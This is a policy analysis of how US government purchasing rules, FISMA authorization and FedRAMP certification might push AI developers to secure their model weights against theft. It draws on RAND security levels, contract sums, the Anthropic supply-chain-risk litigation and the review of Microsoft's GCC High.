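# Government procurement and security authorization as levers on the security of AI developers

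## How a condition of sale could protect model weights

Governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) services usually set security conditions on the sale. In the United States, a seller may need to have its cloud service certified, get an official's authorization before an agency uses it, and accept security clauses that apply for as long as it holds the contract. Several allied countries have their own schemes. Officials wrote most of these conditions to protect government information, but they also apply to companies whose AI models are worth stealing. This has led to the argument that a government that spends enough could make developers secure by refusing to buy from insecure ones, without a new regulator or a licensing law. Whether that works depends on where a developer keeps its models and who might try to steal them.

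### What a thief would take

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best existing models. Its weights fill terabytes, so defenders have some chance of noticing when someone transfers a copy out.

The research organization RAND (2024) explains why weights are worth stealing by comparing costs. Building an equal model from scratch takes data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who has the weights needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power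 to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. Many safeguards are built into the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* points out, and a thief can remove these safeguards and pass the unrestricted model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a thief would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that gives companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

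According to the same safety report, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one leaked frontier model, arguably two, by 2024, with references to models from Meta and Mistral. The two statements are consistent if a leak doesn't count as theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of never became public.

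Evidence of a motive to steal weights is easier to find. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation can work through the ordinary customer interface without taking the weights, so storing the weights more securely would not stop it. Still, firms that go to this much trouble to imitate a model would presumably want its weights.

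A developer usually has more than one copy of a model's weights to protect. RAND lists five settings where these copies may be: model training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. A government deployment, the instance that a public-sector customer uses, normally belongs to one of the last two. The developer's training environment consists of the clusters, storage, code and staff access with which it builds and tests its models, and a copy there is as useful to a thief as any other. RAND notes that an attacker can still steal the weights if a less secure copy exists, however well the developer guards the main system.

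### Five levels of protection

RAND assigns security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a developer's protections would probably defeat. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also put in place everything in SL1 and SL2.

- **SL1** is meant to stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who try the same attack on everyone.
- **SL2** is meant to stop professional opportunists, such as skilled individuals and capable groups making only a moderate effort.
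- **SL3** is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, from industrial spies to disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, the kind they can mount more than 100 times a year.
- **SL5** is meant to stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

To build the scale, RAND's researchers collected 38 ways of obtaining model weights, including stolen credentials, bribery and armed break-in. They asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker, then placed the countermeasures at the lowest level where the attack became feasible. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously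 hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. It offers the benchmarks as rough calibration and explicitly warns that they are not a compliance regime.

Little is publicly known about where developers stand on the scale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met SL3. *Security*, an undated talk, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, and stressed that no one states this publicly. Both are personal judgments. If they are roughly right, a purchase requirement that brought a whole company to a solid SL3 would be progress, but a requirement meant to keep out a foreign intelligence service would have to demand much more.

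### How a federal agency approves a system

The legal duty comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, the head of each agency must protect the information that the agency holds or that others hold for it, and the information systems that it uses or that a contractor runs for it. The protection must be in proportion to the harm a breach would cause.

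NIST, the federal standards institute, turned that duty into a seven-step routine, which its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) Background* describes. The agency first prepares, then categorizes the system by the impact of a failure. Next it selects security measures, called controls, from the catalog NIST SP 800-53. It usually starts with a baseline, a fixed set of controls for systems of Low, Moderate or High sensitivity. An overlay can adapt the baseline to one kind of system or threat. Whoever runs the system puts the controls in place and documents them, and an assessor tests them. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and that formal acceptance is the authorization to operate. Monitoring continues afterward. For cloud services, a government-wide program called FedRAMP certifies that a service has passed a security assessment, so that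 each agency doesn't have to start from the beginning.

An authorization therefore means that the official finds the remaining risk acceptable for the agency's purpose, not that nobody can break in. The statute explicitly considers cost, requiring policies that "cost-effectively reduce information security risks to an acceptable level". National security systems follow the instructions of a separate committee, which adds its own requirements to shared NIST guidance.

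### The customer's data and the developer's asset

The procedure starts from potential harm to the agency's information and operations. Suppose an office uses a chatbot to edit public leaflets. A leak of the drafts would do little harm, so the system ranks low and needs few controls. The chatbot may nevertheless run on a model that a rival state would pay a great deal to own. Theft of that model would hurt the developer, and perhaps the country, but an agency assessing the sensitivity of its leaflets has no obvious place to record that loss.

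If a copy of the weights sits inside the system that the agency approves, the encryption, access limits and logs that guard the agency's files can also guard that copy. But FISMA's duty does not by its own terms extend to the training environment, which ordinarily holds no government files and which nobody runs on the government's behalf. The buyer could write a contract that covers that environment too.

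Federal policy has begun to name the developer's asset as something to protect in its own right. A June executive order (Federal Register, 2026) makes it US policy to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but this statement of policy does not by itself put any duty on developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still in preparation, lists model weights among the components of an AI system and proposes a separate set of controls for developers. (US agencies have written "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" since the executive order of 29 September 2026, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.) The overlays are guidelines, so they would bind a seller only if a buyer required them.

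Some proposed conditions of sale have a purpose other than protecting weights. Reuters reported in the Miami Herald's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that an advocacy group asked the administration to screen advanced models for security threats before release and to withhold contracts from those that fail. Such a review would protect the public from what a model can do, but a model could pass it even if its weights were stored on a poorly secured server.

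### Five premises

The case for purchase requirements as a protection for weights needs five things to be true:

1. The developer wants the sale enough to comply.
2. The requirement covers the systems that hold the weights, either directly or by spillover into the rest of the company.
3. The controls could stop the relevant attacker.
4. Someone truly checks compliance.
5. The cost neither drives sellers away nor wins them exemptions.

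Marlow, an invented developer, trains its models on a rented cluster, where a few hundred researchers work with them. It serves the public from a commercial cloud and wants to sell to a federal department through a separate government cloud. The department will buy only if Marlow meets its security conditions. If all five premises hold, Marlow's weights end up safer wherever they are.

Marlow could decline the sale if the department would bring in 2 percent of its revenue and the conditions would slow its researchers for a year. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a reason to expect otherwise. The federal government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business, so its spending can turn a voluntary framework into a condition of doing business. According to the same analysis, contractors rarely walk away and instead fight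 over terms. In its example, the framework survived but its access window shrank from 90 days to 30. Weakened conditions therefore seem a likelier failure than a refused sale, since they still let both sides announce a deal. A separate Lawfare article notes that rights and remedies also depend on who holds the contract, which legal vehicle governs it and how the model reaches its user. If Marlow's model reached the department inside another contractor's platform, the department might have no contract with Marlow to enforce.

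Suppose instead that Marlow accepts, builds the government cloud to specification and changes nothing else. An attacker then copies the weights from the research cluster. The department's files are still safe, so the approval has served its purpose under FISMA. The weights would be safer only if the authorization boundary (the line around the systems that an assessment examines) included the cluster, or if Marlow extended the improvements there voluntarily. It might do so, because one login system and one set of staff checks for the whole company could be simpler to run than two, but the approval of the government cloud doesn't require it.

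Even controls that reach every system can be the wrong ones. Strong authentication, access logs and prompt software updates make Marlow a hard target for a criminal gang, but a state intelligence service may exploit software flaws that no vendor knows about or recruit an engineer. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack routes likely infeasible for attackers up to the SL3 class and likely feasible for states, and it warned that effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Its SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's High baseline as just one item in a long list that also has measures such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds further controls for the strongest attackers, written as an overlay on the federal catalog. The premise may still hold in part, because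 controls too weak to stop an intelligence service may keep out a thief who would sell the weights to one.

Marlow may also have excellent rules but fail to follow them. Suppose company policy forbids copies of the weights outside the cluster, but a researcher in a hurry leaves one on an unlisted test server. An assessor who reads the policy and samples the listed servers would miss the copy. Under the assessment step in NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), controls must also operate as intended and produce the desired results. RAND's benchmarks give examples of serious checks on weights. At SL3, an elite outside team gets access to the design and code and tests for insider threats, and at SL4, testers try to steal the weights.

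Expense is another problem. RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, and its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Rather than comply, Marlow could ask for a waiver or leave the federal market, in which case the department would buy from a rival that may be no safer. A department that wants the model by autumn will be somewhat tempted to grant a waiver. The developer with the most capable model has the best chance of getting one, and its weights are probably the most worth stealing.

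These premises are also hard to satisfy together. If the department widens the boundary to include the research cluster, or strengthens the controls until they could stop a state, compliance costs more and the sale has to be larger to justify it. If it keeps the conditions cheap enough for every seller to accept, they will tend to cover only the government cloud, with controls whose strength was chosen to protect the government's files. A single package of conditions therefore has to combine wide coverage, strong controls and rigorous checks for the same developer, at a cost that the developer will accept.

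## What the government bought from AI developers, and its bargaining power

A developer will accept security conditions only if losing the government's business would cost it more than meeting them. Between June 2025 and October 2026, US agencies made agreements with most of the leading American AI companies, and enough of the terms are public to estimate what that business was worth. One of them, Anthropic, lost its defense work over a contract term, which provides an example of how the government responds when a seller refuses.

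### Awards of up to $200 million

In June 2025 the Defense Department chose OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to build prototype AI tools for combat and office work under an agreement it valued at $200 million. On 14 July the department's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and to Google and xAI.

HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's award as an "other transaction agreement". Congress lets agencies use these agreements for prototypes without following most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts. Anthropic describes its award as a two-year agreement of the same type. Google's Kelly (2025) announced a "$200 million-ceiling contract", and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) also calls xAI's award a contract. These two awards may also be other transactions, because people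 often call those contracts and the same office made all four awards for much the same purpose. The standard security clauses of defense contracts don't automatically apply to an other transaction, so the department has to negotiate for the security it wants.

The public terms contain little about security. The Defense Department's notice of OpenAI's award gives the purpose, the place of work, the completion date and the amount, but no security condition. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) mentions none for the July awards either. The agreements may well contain unpublished security conditions.

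A ceiling is also only the most the department may spend. As Breaking Defense pointed out, the four awards would total $800 million only if the department exercised all its options, which it had not promised to do. It committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. In HigherGov's record, last modified at the end of March 2026, the total committed was still $2.0 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling, although the department had extended the agreement by a year. OpenAI may earn more from the military through other agreements.

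### A dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases on behalf of the whole government through a program called OneGov. In August 2025, GSA announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA 2025). Anthropic agreed that month to supply Claude to all three branches of government, for $1 per user according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. xAI later offered its Grok model for 42 cents, according to Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*.

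The main selling point of these offers was the price. But according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Claude received FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025, two months before the OneGov agreement. The discount therefore can't have persuaded Anthropic to seek authorization.

### From GenAI.mil to classified networks

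The Defense Department then built its own platform, GenAI.mil. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to give millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors access to it. When the department discussed adding Claude in the fall of 2025, it pressed the condition that the military and its contractors be free to use the model for all lawful purposes. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

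In May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of the eight train frontier models, while others mainly supply chips or cloud services. Vincent reports that they agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", which is again a condition on use. The hosting rules for classified networks don't apply to the developer's other copies of the weights.

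GSA's agreement with Anthropic of 27 October 2026 comes closest to a published security condition. It gives federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies 40 percent off Claude, and MeriTalk reports that it includes models in FedRAMP-authorized environments for sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic's own government product had become generally available with FedRAMP High authorization a month earlier. Buyers pay for what they use, with no minimum. As MeriTalk describes them, the security terms cover only the service that agencies use, not the clusters where Anthropic trains its models.

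### The sums against the sellers' revenue

Comparing the $200 million ceiling with the developers' revenue gives a rough measure of the government's bargaining power. OpenAI reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's revenue at $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The table scales each of Anthropic's figures up to a full year.

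| Developer and period | Revenue at an annual rate | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67.2 billion | 0.3% |

These shares are high estimates because they assume the government pays the whole ceiling in one year. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so its yearly shares are half as large. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue in a little over a day equaled the full $200 million ceiling. The $2 million the department committed to OpenAI was less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue in June 2025. For Google, whose parent company has revenue in the hundreds of billions, even the full ceiling was negligible. The ceiling probably mattered most to xAI, whose business was much smaller.

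Revenue also overstates what a seller stands to lose, since serving the customer costs money. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. If a department actually pays Marlow $100 million a year, Marlow has a reason to spend up to $30 million a year on security it wouldn't otherwise buy. If the department pays only $2 million, that limit falls to $600,000, which might cover two or three security engineers.

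The October 2026 agreement could be worth more. Anthropic estimated that the agreement could save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40 percent discount, the buyers would pay about $1.5 billion, over a period that Anthropic did not specify. That equals about eight days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. No single customer provided more than 10 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year.

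The government's direct payments give it little power over the largest developers, and that power shrinks in any year when their other business grows faster than those payments. A condition that cost Anthropic 1 percent of its revenue would have been worth accepting for the full award in early 2025, but not by 2026.

### What a buyer can demand for a dollar

When the government pays a developer only $1, it has almost no money to withhold. The developer loses money on every heavy user and would be better off financially that year without the deal. Since developers made these offers anyway, they must have expected some other benefit.

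Developers most likely benefit from the discounts through later sales, since a cheap trial can create a paying customer. Anthropic agreed to new pricing, under which agencies pay according to use, four days before its $1 offer was due to expire on 31 October 2026. By then about 500 federal, state and local organizations used Claude, and use across civilian federal agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, by the company's own count. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI discounts with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers are not really free.

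An agency has more bargaining power before it adopts a model, because it loses little by refusing a seller until its staff have built their work around the product. GSA plans to renew OneGov agreements as they expire, so it will have further chances to add security conditions, but its position may be weaker at each renewal.

Developers may also gain prestige from government contracts. Sacra interprets xAI's defense award as a sign that the company was among the leading suppliers. Both xAI and OpenAI used their awards to launch government business units. A bank or hospital that sees the military using a model may worry less about its own data, but it is hard to measure how much business developers win this way.

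The value developers place on access to classified work is easier to observe, because they have already spent time getting it. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. This is fairly good evidence for the first premise, because a frontier developer accepted a long security review to get government work. It is weaker evidence about model weights, since a facility clearance concerns a company's fitness to handle the government's secrets.

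The government also influences other buyers, above all its contractors, so barring a developer from government work is a much stronger threat than cancelling its contract. A company that builds software for the military will avoid a model that it can't use on military projects. If it prefers to use a single model throughout its business, the developer loses civilian sales as well. In court, Anthropic estimated that a complete ban on business with federal agencies and defense contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the Northern District of California noted that the government did not rebut it. Even if the loss were only $2 billion, losing the $200 million award would have cost Anthropic at most a tenth as much.

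GSA has so far used its bargaining power mainly to lower prices. It credits OneGov with more than $1.8 billion in savings, about $1.6 billion of it from AI agreements. Lower prices are a reasonable aim for a purchasing agency, but they leave sellers with less to lose by giving up the contract. If the government wants developers to protect model weights better, it might do better to pay full price and attach security conditions.

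### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began in the GenAI.mil talks. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred some applications. Anthropic agreed to remove most of these limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

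Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

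In the government's view, the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may serve. Emil Michael, technology chief of the Defense Department (which has used the name Department of War since 2025), repeated this argument on television in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he objected that Anthropic barred Claude from battlefield management and weapons development, and asked "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Michael had also claimed in March that Anthropic wanted the military to call it for permission, in real time, whenever an operation needed an exception. The department also argued that it had to trust the company that trained a model because nobody can fully inspect one.

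Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. It had offered to help the military move to another supplier. Its limits on use were only contractual, since it could not see what the military asked Claude, or change or switch off a model after delivery. Anthropic could also point out that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

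### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

On 27 August 2026 the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the designation made under the military's own procurement statute. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violated its right to due process and misapplied the statute. She held that the statute did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott Anthropic in unrelated business. She also stressed that the department could still choose another AI supplier.

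On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, but the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also rejected the argument that the law requires a finding of malice.

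The second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, defense contractors can't use Claude on defense contracts, while GSA sells it to the rest of the government at a discount.

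### Exclusion as a threat

The dispute is an imperfect test of whether a developer would accept security conditions, because Anthropic refused over the two limits, which it presented as essential to its purpose as a company. Few developers would defend weak protection of their own weights on such grounds, and they would more likely object to cost and delay. Anthropic had passed every security review that the government asked of it. The government may therefore have more influence over security than this refusal suggests.

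Still, the strongest threat available did not make Anthropic give way. The company listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, with the designation still in force. But a preliminary injunction had blocked the widest measures, including the contractor boycott, since 26 March, so this doesn't prove that a developer can withstand exclusion. A developer that faced the full ban for a year, or one with less private business, might have yielded. The department did carry out its threat and then signed eight companies on its preferred terms, so other sellers have reason to take its next threat seriously.

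Excluding a developer also hurts the buyer. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". According to Freedom Bunker, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for finding software flaws. A department that still needs a product will find it hard to keep excluding the seller, whether the dispute is over permitted uses or weak security.

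The case may also make developers less willing to spend years getting accredited if they expect to lose their contracts for unrelated reasons. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, FedRAMP High authorization and approval at two of the Defense Department's own cloud security levels. None of this protected its defense business when it disagreed with the department about how its models could be used. Industry associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

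The department did not use its power to protect weights. According to an undisputed account of the 24 February meeting, Hegseth did not claim that Anthropic's models were insecure or open to compromise. The official case concerned what Anthropic itself might do to a model, not theft. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still support a demand for better security in the training environment. If a developer can endanger the military through how it trains or updates a model, so can an intruder in its training systems. Controls against tampering, such as strict limits on who can access the weights, also make the weights harder to steal.

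Two senators have proposed a bill that would use the department's buying power more directly, by requiring AI contractors to report who has access to their weights and to disclose thefts. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with defense AI deals worth $100 million or more. OpenAI's 2025 agreement would meet that threshold if officials count its $200 million ceiling, but not if they count only the $2 million that the department had committed by March 2026.

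## What FedRAMP certification checks and who checks it

An AI developer that sells its model to US agencies as a cloud service will usually need FedRAMP certification. The certification gives each agency evidence, but the agency still has to decide for itself whether to accept the risk of using the service. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program dropped its older term, "FedRAMP authorization", because far too many people thought it meant that the whole government had accepted that risk. The usefulness of the evidence depends on what the tests cover and who carries them out.

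### From application to monitoring

Marlow would first choose a certification class for its government cloud. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, matches Class B to the old Low level, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High. Class A is a new entry class for vendors that plan to move to a higher class later.

Marlow would also choose between two methods of assessment. Rev5 compares the service with a long list of controls from the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53. The newer method, 20x, relies more on measured results and automated tests. A Rev5 vendor usually finds an agency to sponsor it, and that agency reviews the service and signs an authorization to operate before FedRAMP certifies the service. A 20x vendor applies directly to FedRAMP without a sponsor.

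Marlow must then submit a documentation package under the rules FedRAMP (2026) issued in June. The package includes an overview of the service, a "security decision record" and a sample of the reports Marlow will send later. In the decision record, Marlow explains how it meets each requirement and how it knows that it does. The record replaces the old system security plan, because FedRAMP wants to see what a vendor has done and considers the vendor's plans "not particularly relevant". Marlow's own staff must have verified the whole package within the previous seven days.

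An independent assessor, a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes, then tests the service. For Classes B, C and D, the assessor must have finished no more than three months before Marlow applies. If the assessment is older than that but no older than nine months, the assessor can limit its review to what has changed. Class A applicants may skip this step if they have recently passed another accepted assessment, such as a SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial audit of a company's controls.

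FedRAMP's staff review the package and, if they accept it, certify the service. Each agency that wants to use the service then reads the same package before issuing its own authorization.

To keep its certification, Marlow must also find and fix vulnerabilities, report incidents, publish regular status reports and have an assessor return every year. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require the vendor to complete the actions listed in any emergency message from FedRAMP by the stated deadline. FedRAMP calls this "ongoing certification" because many people had come to equate the earlier phrase, "continuous monitoring", with vulnerability scans. These steps apply only to the systems within the authorization boundary.

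### The controls in each class

The Rev5 lists have 155 entries for Class B, 322 for Class C and still more for Class D, counting each control and each numbered enhancement separately. In the first four families of controls, which cover access, training, logging and assessment, Class B has 35 entries, Class C has 78 and Class D has 98.

Several of these controls would make it harder to steal a copy of the weights from the certified service, and a vendor that implemented them all well would probably detect a careless attempt. Even Class B requires multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored data, staff screening and penetration testing. Class C adds least privilege (giving people only the access they need), exercises in which a team imitates real attackers, and analysis of network traffic for covert attempts to send data out.

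The entries are less specific about how well each thing must be done. The federal catalog leaves blanks in many controls, such as how many failed logins should lock an account or how long to keep logs. FedRAMP used to fill in most of these blanks, but under the 2026 rules it has removed most of its values and expects vendors to set their own, hoping they will compete on quality. It also expects government-validated encryption only for sensitive data, and no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive. Two Class C services can therefore have quite different settings, and an agency has to read the decision record to find out which settings the service it is buying has.

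### Automated evidence under 20x

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025 and tested it in pilots for more than a year. The method uses Key Security Indicators, security outcomes that a vendor must show it achieves. They include restricting network traffic, logging changes and replacing passwords with stronger ways to log in. The vendor supplies measurements for each indicator, many of them from automated tests that run continually.

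Suppose Marlow must show that it secures stored information. Under the older approach, it might write a paragraph about its encryption policy and give the assessor some screenshots. Under 20x, a program could check every hour the settings of all storage volumes in the government cloud and report any that are unencrypted. If an engineer switched encryption off, Marlow would find out that day rather than at the next annual assessment.

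| Class | Earlier level | Automated checks per indicator under 20x | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | At least 1, recommended | Required |
| C | Moderate | At least 2, required | Required |
| D | High | At least 4, required | Required |

In late June, FedRAMP launched the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which opened 20x to all vendors. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives 3 August as the opening date for Class A applications and 31 August for Classes B and C. The rules also contain changes for Rev5 vendors, and most of these changes become mandatory on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027 and will keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028.

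The 20x process for Class D, the highest class, is behind those for the other classes. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that FedRAMP planned to pilot it sometime between October 2026 and March 2027. Until the government finishes that work, a developer that wants Class D certification has to use Rev5.

### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of its queue. To qualify, a service had to offer a conversational AI product that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five further criteria:

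- The service has business features such as single sign-on, automatic account setup, role-based access and usage analytics.
- The vendor guarantees to keep customers' data separate and protected.
- At least five large agencies want the service, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
- The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

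None of these covers how the developer protects its model weights. The data guarantee comes closest, because it bars "model information from training on customer data" from leaving the customer's environment without permission. This protects an agency against a developer reusing what a model learned from the agency's files. It wouldn't stop someone from stealing the underlying model, which the developer trained before the agency became a customer.

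The role-based access criterion concerns what the customer can do with the product, so a developer could satisfy it without changing who can reach the weights. Role-based access might help protect the weights a little if the developer applied the same system to its own engineers. FedRAMP chose the criteria to get useful tools to federal workers quickly, and the criteria are sensible for that purpose. But the priority program gave the government a good opportunity to ask for more, since developers wanted a place near the front of the queue.

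ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. OpenAI planned to complete a 20x Low authorization by early November 2025.

### Which AI services have certification

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other software use its models. The company runs a separate FedRAMP environment, where it said agencies could use its most powerful models, including GPT-5.5. Some features still differed from those in the commercial version.

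OpenAI earned this certification during the pilot, before the final rules. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reported in November that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, had become the first company to get a full Class C certification under those rules. The final rules demand more assurance than the pilot did, according to MeriTalk.

| Developer | Service | Certification in November 2026 |
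|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API | 20x Class C (Moderate), pilot |
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform | 20x Class C (Moderate), full |
| Google | Gemini for Government | 20x Class B (Low), pilot |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | High |

Anthropic's Class D certification presumably came through Rev5, because FedScoop found no 20x certifications in that class in early November, though some Anthropic products were among the nearly 100 that had started the 20x process by then.

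The table is a poor guide to how well each company protects its model weights. Each entry covers one service, and its class reflects which government customers the vendor wanted to reach and how much of the paperwork it had completed. Google may protect its models better than Perplexity does, even though Gemini for Government is in a lower class than Perplexity's service.

### The GCC High case

Purchase requirements can protect model weights only if someone actually checks that sellers comply. The best-documented test of FedRAMP's checking is its review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. Dudley and Burke (2026) reconstructed that review for the news organization ProPublica in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, using internal documents and interviews with people involved, some of whom spoke anonymously.

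The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and began using it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams of how data moved between servers and where the company encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult. The reviewers suggested starting with just the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that still didn't show where encryption happened.

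This went on for three years. FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but never got past Exchange. According to former members of the team, Amazon and Google routinely provided diagrams of this kind. In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which tried to work from other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High, and it found fundamental problems with how promptly Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and fixed them. Its summary reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized the product on 26 December 2024.

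FedRAMP approved GCC High because agencies already relied on it. According to the same summary, a refusal would affect several of them, and the team judged it better value to approve the product with conditions and further oversight. Defense contractors were also using it, and some feared for their contracts if it was never authorized. FedRAMP attached a report to the authorization that warned agencies of unknown risks.

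One such risk came to light in 2025, when ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers based in China to service sensitive government systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department, which barred non-US citizens from maintaining its systems, learned of this from the reporting. Microsoft's written security plan hadn't mentioned foreign engineers, but the company says it told Justice officials before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

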